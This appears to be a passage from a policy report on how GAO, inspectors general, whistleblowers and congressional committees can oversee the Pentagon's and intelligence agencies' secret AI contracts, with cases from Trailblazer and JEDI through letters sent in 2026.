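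ODNI's *Comptroller General Access to Intelligence Community Information* (2011), usually called Intelligence Community Directive 114, took effect on 30 June 2011. It requires agencies to cooperate with GAO "to the fullest extent possible". They may not refuse GAO categorically, or withhold information solely because the national intelligence budget pays for a programme. If an agency decides that GAO should not have a particular document, it must look for another way to meet the request. If it still refuses, it must give GAO its reasons in writing and send ODNI a copy.

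The exceptions are broad. Agencies may not give GAO information about intelligence sources and methods or about covert action. They must also generally withhold material that falls within the intelligence committees' remit if GAO wants it for a review of "core national intelligence capabilities and activities". The directive lists four of these:

- intelligence collection operations
- intelligence analyses and analytical techniques
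- counterintelligence operations
- intelligence funding

Whether GAO can review a spy agency's AI model may depend on what GAO wants to examine. An agency that uses a model to summarise intercepted messages can call it an analytical technique and refuse GAO access. A review of how the agency chose the supplier and whether it tested the product looks more like ordinary contract management. Gene Dodaro, then Comptroller General, testified in 2018 that GAO had recently managed to review contract management and a facilities matter at the intelligence agencies. But an agency that wanted to refuse such a review could say that the price of the model was "intelligence funding".

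Dodaro had foreseen this problem in an April 2011 letter to the director of national intelligence. He welcomed the presumption of cooperation but feared that agencies would interpret "core" too broadly, as they had "intelligence", according to Secrecy News' *Intelligence Agencies Are Told to Cooperate with GAO*. A congressional official told Secrecy News that GAO was better off with the directive than without it, and that its effect would depend on how each agency interpreted the wording.

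The CIA interpreted the directive broadly. Its internal rule for carrying it out, which McClanahan quotes, drops the word "core" and adds "intelligence capabilities related to national intelligence activities" to the list of excluded subjects. The rule applies even if an intelligence committee has asked GAO to do the work. In that case, the CIA sends the excluded material directly to the committee rather than to GAO's auditors.

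The agencies have a serious argument for limiting GAO's access, since every additional reader increases the risk of a leak and the intelligence committees already have a legal right to the material. But those committees have small staffs and would want GAO's help with a technical contract for an AI model.

McClanahan's conclusion that the authority the directive leaves to GAO "amounts to basically nothing" is too strong. Two intelligence agencies, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency, took part in GAO's recent work on AI. But both belong to the Pentagon, and under the directive a department's own rules govern GAO's access unless national intelligence money pays for the activity. The CIA has no parent department, so McClanahan's description fits it better.

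### GAO's review of AI purchases

The April 2026 report shows what GAO can learn when agencies cooperate. GAO examined 13 AI purchases in depth at the Pentagon, the General Services Administration and the departments of Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs. The auditors read 44 contracts and agreements awarded between September 2018 and February 2025 and interviewed the officials who ran the projects. They picked the 13 to cover different kinds of AI, contracts and stages of development. Because the sample was not random, the findings do not generalize to all federal AI purchases.

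Four of the purchases the auditors examined were military: Maven, an image analysis system used to find potential targets; an Air Force chatbot called NIPRGPT; and two Army projects. Officials admitted that the Pentagon had originally funded Maven without well-defined requirements, to get it working quickly, and so could not hold suppliers to their weekly deliverables. They were adding performance measures to later contracts. The Army described turning down an offer of AI targeting software for a new combat vehicle at about $300,000 per vehicle per year, which would have come to more than $500 million a year in licence fees.

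Someone had to read the contracts and then ask the people who managed them what had gone wrong, because a committee could not easily find such facts in a budget table.

GAO also found that none of the four agencies systematically recorded what it had learned from buying AI. It recommended that all four start doing so, and they agreed. These records would help future buyers avoid repeating mistakes, but the recommendation is modest given that officials were already using AI to find targets.

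GAO had to rely on the Pentagon to find the projects. Most federal agencies must publish an inventory of their uses of AI, and GAO used these inventories to choose its civilian cases. The Pentagon doesn't have to publish one, so the auditors worked with Pentagon officials to go through a classified list of more than 200 AI activities.

There are sound reasons to keep such a list secret, but omissions are harder to catch when outsiders cannot compare it with what they already know. Requiring the Pentagon to keep a complete classified inventory and show it to the cleared committees would preserve the secrecy and give auditors a more reliable starting point.

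The report contains little about the Pentagon's four AI agreements of July 2025. GAO said it had reviewed the "highly publicized" AI deals of that fiscal year only "to a lesser extent". It mentioned the $200 million ceilings and the aim of speeding up the use of advanced AI, and described the general advantages and risks of other transaction agreements. The newest contract in its sample was five months old when the Pentagon signed the agreements.

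GAO could return to these agreements in a classified report. It issued classified reports in two of the three reviews that the DoD Inspector General examined, one on nuclear forces and the other on new Army and Marine Corps units. A committee could ask GAO to read the complete agreements and compare them with what officials and companies have said in public.

### Three people in ten posts

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines the Pentagon's "Responsible AI" programme, which is meant to make the department's AI systems safe and trustworthy. In 2022 the department divided the programme into 64 tasks. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which awarded the four $200 million agreements, is in charge of the programme.

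The Pentagon's AI oversight office had filled only three of its 10 authorised responsible AI posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 tasks were still unfinished in April (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). A council meant to coordinate the work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told GAO they had been busy with other priorities, including guidance on generative AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a news report on GAO's findings, the office was unlikely to fill the vacancies while it was being reorganised.

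GAO asked 10 parts of the military, including the armed services and two intelligence agencies, about one AI project each. Nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or had begun to. But four of the 10 projects had no requirements matching the Defense Department's responsible AI principles, and three respondents were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the AI's output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

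Two of the answers bear directly on secret contracts. Bot Mutiny reports that the Marine Corps said the department's responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment. The Air Force said its suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. People using a model on a classified network may therefore have fewer ways to check it than people using one for routine office work.

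These findings are limited because ten projects are a small share of the 378 uses of AI that the Pentagon counted in February 2026, and the organisations themselves supplied the answers. Unfilled posts and unfinished tasks do not prove that any particular system is dangerous. A few of the tasks may also matter less than they did in 2022. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy redefined responsible AI to include using models free of company policies that might limit lawful military use, so the office could complete its list without providing the kind of restraint that Anthropic had wanted in its contract.

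The staffing figures are still worrying. Owen Daniels of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Oliverio that "Responsible AI should be considered the same as operationally effective AI", since operators learn from testing what a system can and cannot do. The Pentagon was adding AI companies to its classified networks while most of the jobs for this work were vacant.

The department accepted both of GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the staff shortage, but it does not have to carry them out. GAO had already recommended improvements to the Pentagon's AI workforce planning in December 2023, and in 2026 it suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to act on its earlier advice. According to Legis1, the Pentagon had 1,567 open GAO recommendations in July 2026, 53 of which GAO considered a priority.

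### What Congress does not know about other transaction agreements

GAO has also checked the information that Congress receives about other transaction agreements, the legal form the AI agreements took. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) reports that the Pentagon's spending commitments through these agreements grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2016 to over $18 billion in 2024. About 90 percent of the money committed from 2021 to 2024 went to prototypes.

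The Pentagon could not tell how many prototypes built under other transaction agreements led to something the military used. A successful prototype can lead to another such agreement or to an ordinary contract, and the department did not systematically track the ordinary contracts. It asked its staff to collect them by hand for a yearly report to Congress. GAO checked the 48 contracts listed in the 2023 report and found that only seven belonged there. Most of the others were other transaction agreements. Officials blamed a data field they had accidentally left off the form, and they restored it the next year.

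This was probably a clerical mistake, but it affected oversight. The committees wanted to know whether an unusual way of buying worked, and 85 percent of the entries in one part of the answer they received were wrong. If one of the AI prototypes leads to an ordinary production contract, Congress may have trouble connecting the two in the department's data.

The report also casts doubt on the common justification that these agreements bring in new suppliers. Between 2021 and 2024, about 94 percent of the money went to agreements with significant participation by a "nontraditional" contractor, but the Pentagon did not know how much of it those contractors received. A large company that has worked for the government before can still qualify as nontraditional, because the definition depends on whether it has recently had contracts under certain federal accounting rules. GAO's list of the 10 biggest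 recipients includes Microsoft, with $1.7 billion, as a nontraditional contractor.

Officials on ten of the 18 weapon projects that GAO studied planned to switch to an ordinary contract for production after the prototype, partly because it gives the government a better view of the contractor's costs. Congress could reasonably ask why the same reasoning should not apply to an AI model once it has moved beyond a trial.

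### When a losing bidder complains

GAO can also examine a secret purchase without a request from Congress. Under a 1984 law, a company that loses a competition for a federal contract can protest to GAO. If the company files in time, the agency must normally suspend the contract while GAO decides, which takes at most 100 days. GAO's lawyers read the agency's records of how it compared the offers, including classified records. Lawyers for the losing company may see protected documents under an order that bars them from sharing the contents with their client.

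In 2021 the National Security Agency awarded Amazon Web Services a cloud computing contract called "WildandStormy", worth up to $10 billion, without announcing it. Microsoft, which had lost the competition, filed a protest with GAO on 21 July. The public learned of the contract in August, when the trade publication Nextgov reported the protest. On 29 October GAO ruled that parts of the agency's evaluation had been unreasonable and recommended that the agency compare the offers again. The agency did so and chose Amazon a second time in April 2022.

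This was fire-alarm oversight of a secret programme. It worked because the agency had told two competitors about the programme, and one of them had billions of dollars at stake. GAO was deciding only whether the agency had treated the bidders properly. Nobody had asked it whether moving the agency's data to a commercial cloud was wise.

Bid protests are a much weaker check on the AI agreements of July 2025, which are other transaction agreements. The law does not count these as procurement contracts, so GAO reviews only whether the agency was allowed to use one, not how it picked the winner. Oracle won on this ground in 2018, after the Pentagon gave REAN Cloud a production deal originally worth up to $950 million. GAO found that the prototype agreement had not provided for a production deal and that REAN Cloud had not finished the prototype.

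A rival could cite the Oracle ruling in a protest if the Pentagon rushed one of the AI companies into production, but the most likely rivals have their own Pentagon agreements to protect. Anthropic has more reason to complain than most, but protests are of little use to a company that the government calls a supply chain risk. One of the two laws behind that label, signed in January 2011, covers sabotage of military computer systems. If the defence secretary uses that law to limit what the government discloses about a decision, neither GAO nor a court may review the decision in a bid protest.

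### GAO under pressure

GAO's powers depend on the person in charge, since only the Comptroller General can demand a record from an agency head or decide to sue for it. Comptroller General Gene Dodaro's 15-year term ended in December 2025, and Orice Williams Brown, GAO's chief operating officer, became acting head. A commission of congressional leaders recommends candidates for the permanent post, the president then nominates a successor, and the Senate must confirm the choice. Only Congress can remove a Comptroller General from office.

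Congress also controls GAO's budget, and in 2025 the House Appropriations Committee proposed cutting it from about $812 million to $415 million. Supporters wanted GAO to concentrate on work Congress had requested. A cut of that size would have hurt requested work too, and GAO would have struggled to protect long audits by cleared specialists. The Senate's version and the law Congress passed in November both kept the budget level.

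GAO's main dispute with the executive branch in 2025 was over money that agencies refused to spend. The *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* lets the Comptroller General sue to make an agency release funds Congress has provided. During 2025, GAO found that several agencies had unlawfully withheld funds, including money for electric vehicle chargers. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, rejected its findings and said that GAO should not exist. In May, GAO also turned away a team from the Department of Government Efficiency, President Trump's cost-cutting initiative, because GAO is part of the legislative branch.

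The Pentagon was still answering GAO's questions about military AI in autumn 2026, even though the administration disputed GAO's right to exist. The Pentagon showed GAO its classified list of AI activities, answered the survey on responsible AI and accepted every recommendation made to it in the two AI reports.

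## Inspectors general and whistleblowers

An inspector general (IG) works inside an agency and reports to both its head and Congress, whereas GAO works for Congress and has to ask the Pentagon for what it needs. IGs are therefore well placed to read a secret AI contract, but they are easier to obstruct, because the defence secretary can stop some of their audits and the president can remove them. IGs also depend on tips from insiders, who will not come forward if they expect to lose their careers.

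### Getting into a secret contract

Congress created most inspector general (IG) offices through the Inspector General Act of 1978. The Pentagon, the National Security Agency and the National Reconnaissance Office each have an IG. FedLexGraph's *Chapter 4*, an unofficial copy of the act, lists the two agencies alongside whole departments. IGs choose their own audits. Members of Congress often request one, but an IG can decline unless a law requires it.

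An inspector general's (IG's) staff hold security clearances. For a special access programme, officials must also "read in" each auditor, which means admitting that person to the programme by name. The Inspector General Act entitles IGs to all of their agency's records, and an agency normally cannot withhold records on the ground that they are classified.

IGs can also subpoena documents from companies. GAO may need a contract clause to see OpenAI's papers, but the Pentagon's IG does not.

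The Pentagon's IG can compel people outside the government to testify after giving the attorney general seven days' notice. The U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* excludes federal employees from this power, so the IG must obtain their testimony by other means. That usually works because employees who refuse to cooperate can face discipline, but it works less well when the department's own lawyers tell them not to answer. The IG could force an AI company's engineer to describe how the military used a model, but could not force the official who ordered its use to testify.

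Inspectors general (IGs) report to Congress twice a year. If an IG reports a particularly serious problem, the agency head must send that report to Congress within seven days, and may add comments but may not suppress it.

### The security veto

Agency heads normally may not stop an IG's audit. Congress made an exception for the Pentagon when it gave the department an IG in 1982. The defence secretary may forbid an audit, an investigation, a subpoena or access to information if it involves any of five subjects:

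- sensitive operational plans
- intelligence
- counterintelligence
- other Pentagon units' criminal investigations related to national security
- anything else whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security

The secretary must decide that the ban is necessary to preserve national security interests. The inspector general then has 30 days to tell the armed services committees and other relevant committees about it, and the secretary has another 30 days to send them the reasons. Congress could therefore wait two months for an explanation. It cannot overrule the secretary under this provision and would have to use its control over funding or pass a law.

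There is no well-known case of a defence secretary using the veto over IG audits, though the public would not see a classified notice to the committees. The veto may still affect which audits an IG proposes. It could cover most classified uses of frontier AI, since sorting intercepted messages concerns intelligence and helping to plan strikes concerns operational plans. An audit of the price or the choice of supplier would be harder to stop if the auditors did not need to see what the model was doing.

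Other departments, including Treasury, Justice and Homeland Security, have similar rules. PolicyRisk's *§421 Additional Provisions with Respect to the Department of Energy* describes the energy secretary's power to keep certain nuclear and intelligence information from the department's IG. The secretary must explain the decision to the IG in writing within seven days, and the IG then has 30 days to tell Congress. The CIA director and the director of national intelligence can also stop their IGs' work, but must give the intelligence committees their reasons within seven days.

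The case for the veto is that an audit creates more copies of a secret and reveals it to more people, sometimes during an operation. A president may also reasonably want an accountable cabinet member, rather than an auditor, to decide whether to take that risk. The notice to Congress is meant to discourage misuse of the veto.

### From a complaint to a committee

Suppose an NSA analyst discovers that a model that summarises intercepted messages invents some of them, and that managers have told Congress it is reliable. Giving the evidence to a newspaper would be a crime. Under the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998, the analyst can report it to an inspector general as an "urgent concern". This means a serious problem or breach of law in an intelligence activity, a false statement to Congress, or a reprisal for reporting an urgent concern.

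The IG has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible. If it does, the IG sends it to the agency head, who has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees. If the IG does not find the complaint credible or does not forward it accurately, the analyst may go to the committees directly, but must first tell the agency head through the IG and follow the agency's directions for contacting the committees securely.

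A complaint can fail at several points on this path. The IG may find it not credible. Officials may argue that it is not an urgent concern, because the law excludes differences of opinion about public policy, and a complaint that a model is too unreliable for its job can sound like a policy disagreement. The agency head may also not forward the complaint.

In 2019, an intelligence officer filed a complaint about President Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president. Michael Atkinson, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies, found it credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it from the intelligence committees after Justice Department lawyers concluded that it did not concern an intelligence activity. Atkinson told the committees in September that the complaint existed. His disclosure led the administration, under heavy political pressure, to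 release it later that month. Trump dismissed Atkinson in April 2020.

### Who is protected

Whistleblower protections depend on a person's employer and workplace. The U.S. Code prohibits an inspector general (IG) from revealing an employee's identity without consent unless disclosure is unavoidable, and bars officials from punishing employees for complaining to an IG. It treats members of the armed forces as Pentagon employees for this purpose. The ban on reprisals does not protect people who knowingly make false complaints.

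Contractors' staff are not federal employees, so different whistleblower laws protect them. Section 4701 of Title 10 bars reprisals against employees of defence contractors who report gross waste, violations of law related to a contract, or a specific danger to public safety. They may report to an IG, Congress, GAO or their own managers, among others. The IG investigates reprisal complaints, and the department can order the company to reinstate the employee.

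This law may not protect the engineers whom OpenAI places with military units. It refers to contracts and grants, and an other transaction agreement is neither a procurement contract nor a grant. A court might read "contract" broadly enough to include one, but an engineer would have to report wrongdoing before finding out. Congress could settle the matter with a short amendment.

Protections also depend on where the employee works. Section 4701 excludes most disclosures about intelligence agencies' activities. In 2018 Congress extended a separate law against reprisals to contractors' employees at those agencies, but that law leaves enforcement to the president and gives employees no ordinary right to sue. The 1998 act gives contractors' staff at the NSA and three other Pentagon intelligence agencies the same path to the committees as the analyst in the example. An engineer at Central Command,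 which runs operations in the Middle East, does not have that path. The engineer can call the IG's hotline, but the act does not require anyone to forward the complaint to Congress within a week.

An agency can also suspend an engineer's security clearance, which keeps the engineer out of the building. The Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that an appeals board may not review the merits of such a decision. Federal law bans taking away a clearance as a reprisal, but the motive is hard to prove. OpenAI could also reassign an engineer who had annoyed its customer, without giving a reason. Only a few of a company's engineers might work with a unit, so even an anonymous complaint could reveal who wrote it.

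### Trailblazer

The best-documented case of insiders reporting a secret technology contract is about twenty years old. In the late 1990s, NSA engineers built ThinThread, a prototype for sorting the growing volume of digital communications. The agency's director, Michael Hayden, instead chose a much larger programme, Trailblazer, and signed its charter in March 2000. The main contractor was SAIC, a large defence company.

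William Binney, Kirk Wiebe and Ed Loomis, who favoured ThinThread, retired from the NSA in October 2001. In September 2002 they complained to the Pentagon's inspector general, together with Diane Roark, who had monitored the agency for the House Intelligence Committee. Thomas Drake, then a senior NSA official, did not sign the complaint but gave information to the investigators, according to Washingtonian's *Indictment Continues Obama Administration's War on Leaks* (2011).

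The complainants alleged that the NSA had wasted money on Trailblazer, ignored solutions to urgent security needs, and altered or suppressed studies. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Requirements for the TRAILBLAZER and THINTHREAD Systems* (2004), released in heavily redacted form, describes the audit that followed, which ran from April 2003 to May 2004. Many interviewees asked to remain anonymous "for fear of management reprisal".

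A study ordered by the House Intelligence Committee had already found in July 2001 that Trailblazer was poorly executed and too expensive. According to a less redacted copy of their report, the auditors similarly concluded that the NSA was using its resources inefficiently on a system that could not fully exploit the data available to it. They recommended an outside assessment before officials approved the next stage. The NSA rejected two of the report's six recommendations and accepted the others only in part. Its director replied that the world's leading experts had reviewed the agency's approach and were confident in it.

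The NSA's testers found no technical obstacle to using ThinThread in March 2002, but reported that it lacked user instructions, a detailed schedule, clear goals and a process for correcting faults. Hayden turned it down because lawyers doubted it would work on a global scale and feared it would collect too much data on Americans, according to The Intercept's *Former CIA Analyst Sues Defense Department to Vindicate NSA Whistleblowers* (2017). The auditors' criticism of Trailblazer therefore does not prove that ThinThread would have succeeded.

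The NSA abandoned Trailblazer in 2006. Loomis estimated that it had cost nearly a billion dollars. The IG's report stayed secret, and by then the complainants had concluded that official channels would not get their concerns the attention they wanted.

In July 2007 FBI agents investigating a leak to the press searched the homes of the four people who had signed the complaint. Prosecutors never charged them. Drake, who had been in touch with a newspaper reporter, resigned under pressure in 2008. In April 2010 prosecutors charged him with ten felonies. Five were under the Espionage Act, Smithsonian Magazine's *Leaks and the Law* reports. Prosecutors dropped all ten before trial. Drake pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, exceeding authorised use of a computer, and received a year's probation, according to FAS's *USA v. Thomas A. Drake*.

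John Crane, an assistant IG whom the Pentagon IG's office had fired in 2013, publicly accused senior officials there of destroying records, altering audits and retaliating against whistleblowers (Government Executive, 2016). The Office of Special Counsel, which handles federal employees' complaints, referred the allegation of destroyed evidence to the Justice Department's IG. The South China Morning Post reported that the referral gave credence to Drake's claim that the Pentagon's IG had failed to protect his identity.

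The Justice Department's IG found no evidence that the Pentagon IG's office had improperly destroyed documents related to the audit, and the Special Counsel closed the case in September 2018, according to Government Executive's *Pentagon IG Staff Cleared of Misconduct Charges, Anti-Semitism* (2018). Crane accused the investigators of protecting their own. Whoever was right, settling a complaint about how an IG had treated a whistleblower took more than two years. Although the audit had broadly supported the complainants, an NSA employee watching these events could reasonably have decided to stay quiet.

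### The JEDI cloud review

In July 2018 the Pentagon invited bids for the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years, which it planned to award to a single supplier. That October two Republican members of the House, Steve Womack and Tom Cole, asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate whether officials had written the requirements to suit one company, widely assumed to be Amazon. The Pentagon gave the contract to Microsoft a year later. Amazon blamed its loss on pressure from the White House, and a book by a former Pentagon aide alleged that Trump had told the defence secretary to "screw Amazon".

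In April 2020 the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Report on the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) Cloud Procurement* concluded that the decision to use one supplier was lawful and that the selection had followed the rules. The office had interviewed more than 80 people and examined about 32 gigabytes of emails and documents. It found that two officials had committed ethical violations and that the department had improperly given Amazon confidential information about Microsoft's bid. It didn't assess whether Microsoft's bid was better, although a court had found two months earlier that the department had probably made a mistake in evaluating part of it.

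The IG could not fully investigate the White House's role. The Pentagon's lawyers told several witnesses not to answer questions about contacts with the White House, citing the presidential communications privilege, which protects a president's confidential discussions with advisers. The IG sent the lawyers a list of questions for each witness so that the White House could decide which ones the privilege covered. In February 2020, after repeated requests, the White House offered to let witnesses answer in writing, but it would review the answers first and would not say how many questions it would allow. The IG refused because investigators could not have asked follow-up questions or known whether the answers were complete.

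Breaking Defense called the report "as remarkable for what it leaves out as what it says". The IG still found that most of the officials who chose Microsoft were unknown to the White House, and none of those interviewed reported feeling pressured. This is good evidence about the people who scored the bids, but weaker evidence about the senior officials who had set the terms of the competition.

The White House did not need the security veto, which would have required the IG to notify Congress and the defence secretary to give reasons. Its instruction to witnesses triggered neither requirement, and Congress learned of it because the IG described it in the report. A future IG investigating why the Pentagon chose certain AI companies, or why it dropped Anthropic, could face the same instruction.

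The IG's review is still disputed. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who has long defended whistleblowers, received a memorandum from Senate investigators that reported new whistleblower allegations about how the IG had conducted it (reproduced in Grassley 2021). The Pentagon cancelled JEDI in July 2021. In June 2026, Grassley accused the IG's office of telling the Senate Judiciary Committee, in effect, that it had no role in overseeing the matter, and called the office's reply a "textbook example" of what an IG should not do (Grassley 2026). His complaint suggests that IGs can also resist congressional oversight.

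### The removals of January 2025

On 24 January 2025, four days after Trump's second inauguration, more than a dozen inspectors general (IGs) received an email dismissing them because of "changing priorities", according to a letter that House Oversight Democrats (2025) sent to 24 agencies. Robert Storch, the Pentagon's IG, was among them. A president may remove an IG, but a 2022 law requires 30 days' notice to Congress with detailed, case-specific reasons. Trump gave no notice, and the reason in the email was not detailed.

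Storch and seven other inspectors general sued over their removal. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes of the federal district court in Washington held that Trump had plainly broken the law, but she declined to reinstate them, reasoning that the president could give the required notice and remove them again 30 days later. The notice rule gives Congress a chance to object, but a president loses little by ignoring it if courts will not reinstate the IGs he removes. The broader dispute over presidential firings continues. CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test* reported in August 2026 that in the autumn an appeals court would consider the dismissal of two immigration judges.

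The Democrats' letter also says that IG offices across the government have lost experienced auditors and investigators, as well as timely access to agency information. In October 2025 the White House budget office withheld money from the council that supports the IGs, and many of their websites went offline, including pages for submitting complaints. The budget office released some of the money after senior Republican senators objected.

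The administration has given several reasons for wanting more control over IGs. The budget office called them corrupt and partisan, and Trump's lawyers argue that the Constitution gives the president authority over officials who exercise executive power. House Republicans have a narrower criticism, about how misconduct in IG offices is investigated. The Daily Signal's *Who's Watching the Watchdogs?* reports that, after a critical audit, the House Oversight Committee's Republican leaders demanded documents from the IGs' council about how it handles such misconduct. Crane's long case suggests that this criticism has merit.

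In a speech to senior officers on 30 September 2025, Hegseth said the inspector general process had become a weapon that put "complainers, ideologues and poor performers in the driver's seat". He promised an end to anonymous and repeat complaints and ordered officials to screen complaints faster. Faster screening would be welcome, because a false accusation can stall an officer's promotion for a year or more. Banning anonymous complaints is harder to justify, because on a secret programme the people who know most are also the easiest to identify. House Oversight Democrats' *Letter to Pete Hegseth* (2025) requested documents about the overhaul and quoted experts who called it "a coordinated assault" on oversight.

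Hegseth ordered these changes while the IG was investigating him. The leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee had asked for a review of his messages on Signal, a commercial messaging app, about strikes in Yemen. In December 2025 the office, then under an acting IG, reported that he had violated department policy. The Washington Examiner's *Democrats call for Hegseth to resign* reports that he did not give an interview but submitted written answers. The episode is mixed evidence of the office's independence, since the office published a finding against the secretary who supervised it but could not compel him to give an interview.

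The Senate Armed Services Committee held a hearing in September 2025 on Platte Moring, Trump's nominee for Defense Department inspector general (Senate Armed Services Committee (2025)). Moring had taken over by June 2026, when Grassley wrote to him about JEDI. His office would now handle any review of the AI agreements.

### Has an inspector general reviewed the AI agreements?

By early December 2026, no inspector general had published a review of the Pentagon's agreements with frontier AI companies, though a classified review may exist. The Pentagon's inspector general has examined military AI before, including in a 2022 evaluation of how the Pentagon managed contracts for Project Maven, so the office could examine these agreements too.

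The closest recent audit concerns Advana, a platform that collects data from 437 Pentagon systems. The office that awarded the four AI agreements also runs Advana. According to MeriTalk, the IG found that the office had not put several required controls on the connections between Advana and the systems that feed it, which creates security and operational risks. The audit did not concern frontier models, but a model that draws on bad data will give bad answers.

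The main request from Congress came in September 2026, when Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, the senior Democrats on the Senate's intelligence, armed services and defence spending panels, asked for investigations of two reported military AI failures. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) describes their letter. In one, an AI targeting platform reportedly relied on outdated geographical data in a strike on Minab, Iran. In the other, the military reportedly called off an operation to intercept a target after Special Operations Command Pacific circulated intelligence that may have included information invented by AI. The senators relied on press reports and offered no evidence of their own.

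The three senators addressed the letter to Hegseth and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and asked them to give IGs unrestricted access. Both officials can block IG investigations on security grounds, so the senators were in effect asking them not to. No IG had published findings on either incident by early December. If Hegseth or Clayton blocked an investigation, the law would require that the senators' committees be notified, though the public might never hear of it.

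The senators asked how the military used AI, not how the Pentagon bought it. In August 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote directly to the IG about purchasing, asking for an investigation of Pentagon awards to companies with ties to the Trump family. Her office's *Letter to DoD IG re Corruption in Pentagon Awards Process* (2026) says that the department and the White House had repeatedly failed to explain how they made these awards or what ethics rules applied. A month earlier, Warren had sent her questions about the AI agreements on classified networks to Hegseth, not to the IG.

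## Letters, subpoenas and court-ordered disclosure

Warren could ask Hegseth for the AI agreements but could not compel him to provide them. Any member of Congress may write to an agency, but with few exceptions only a committee can make a legally binding demand, and the majority party controls the committees. In 2026 Republicans held both chambers, while almost all the known letters about AI contracts came from Democrats.

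### Who can demand what

| Step | Who can take it | What happens after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Letter | Any member | Nothing, legally |
| Hearing | A committee's chair | An invited witness can decline |
| Subpoena | A committee or subcommittee, by vote or through its chair | The committee can seek a contempt vote |
| Hold on a nomination | Any senator | The nominee waits, or the majority spends time overriding the hold |
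| Contempt | Usually the full House or Senate | Prosecution or a lawsuit |
| Publishing classified material | The intelligence committees | If the president objects, the full chamber can decide |

In 2017 the Justice Department's lawyers concluded that agencies have no duty to answer individual members of Congress, including the senior minority members of committees. Agencies often answer anyway, because members vote on their budgets. The Senate Armed Services Committee, on which Warren sits, uses its standard questionnaire to ask nominees to promise timely replies to letters from its individual members, but nobody can enforce the promise.

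A 1928 law gives the minority a little more power. Any seven members of the House Oversight Committee, or any five of its Senate counterpart, may request information from an executive agency on matters within the committee's remit, and the agency must provide it. It is unclear whether courts will enforce this requirement. An appeals court ruled in 2020 that members could sue over a refusal, but the members dropped their case in 2023 before the Supreme Court could hear it, and the Court vacated the ruling. Seven Democrats on the House committee could still try to use the law to get information about the AI agreements.

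Committee chairs choose hearing topics. On most committees, the minority may call its own witnesses for at least one day, but officials invited only by the minority can decline to attend.

A subpoena is a legal order to testify or produce documents. Many House chairs can issue one alone, while Senate committees more often need a vote or the senior minority member's consent. A minority member can propose a subpoena during a meeting and seek votes from a few members of the majority. In July 2025 Summer Lee, a Democrat, proposed a subpoena for the Justice Department's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and a House Oversight subcommittee approved it with the votes of three Republicans.

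A hold, the strongest tool a single senator has, is a refusal to let the Senate confirm a nominee by unanimous consent. The majority must then spend scarce time on the nomination or settle the senator's complaint. In late 2023 Senator Ron Wyden blocked the nominee to lead the NSA until the agency said whether it bought Americans' data. The NSA's director then confirmed in writing that it bought records of Americans' internet use, and Wyden published the letter. Anthropic raised a similar question about purchased data two years later. Holds on civilian nominees have since weakened because the Senate's majority began confirming large groups of them in a single vote in autumn 2025. Holds on generals and admirals remain effective because the Senate normally approves military promotions by unanimous consent.

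Enforcing a subpoena through contempt is slow when the target is a serving official. The House or Senate can refer a person who defies a subpoena to the Justice Department for prosecution, but the department does not prosecute officials who withhold papers because the president has claimed executive privilege. The House held Attorney General Eric Holder in contempt in 2012 over papers about a failed operation against gun trafficking. The department declined to prosecute, the House sued, and the two sides settled in 2019, long after Holder had left office. A federal statute lets the Senate enforce its subpoenas in court, but not against federal officials acting in their official capacity.

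The Senate Intelligence Committee can vote to publish classified information. The president has five days to object, and the full Senate can then decide. The House committee has a similar rule. In 2018 its Republican majority used the rule, with the president's approval, to release a memorandum criticising the FBI's surveillance of a former Trump campaign adviser. An individual member can also read a secret aloud, as Senator Mike Gravel did with the Pentagon Papers in 1971. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in Congress, though their own chamber can expel them.

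### The letters of 2026

The first organised request came from outside Congress. On 26 February, the day before Anthropic's deadline, the watchdog group Common Cause (2026) wrote to the leaders of both armed services committees, both intelligence committees and the House Oversight Committee. The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, and Young Americans for Liberty, a libertarian student group, also signed the letter. They asked the committees to call Hegseth to testify in open and classified sessions, and to obtain the negotiating terms and the legal analysis behind the Pentagon's "all lawful purposes" standard. They also wanted regular reports on AI in classified systems.

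The groups were right to send the request to these committees, which can issue subpoenas, but their legal argument was weaker. They wrote that Pentagon policy already required "meaningful human control" over lethal force, when it calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a looser standard. Axios' *Congress urged to probe Pentagon-Anthropic clash* reported that Warner and Coons criticised the Pentagon, while a House Armed Services staff member said only that the committee was tracking the dispute.

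Whitesides (2026), a House Democrat, wrote to Hegseth on 27 February asking for a pause and a prompt response, but requested no documents. Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation that afternoon.

A few days later Mike Rogers, the chair of House Armed Services, explained why the committee would not press for details. For its article *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used*, NOTUS had asked whether a person always approved strikes in Iran. "My plate is full already", Rogers said. "I'm not looking for detail like that." Rogers had a war to oversee and could not pursue everything, but a minority letter matters less when the chair, who controls the subpoenas, does not want the answer. Adam Smith, the committee's senior Democrat, said he would push for classified briefings. Neither side has announced that any took place.

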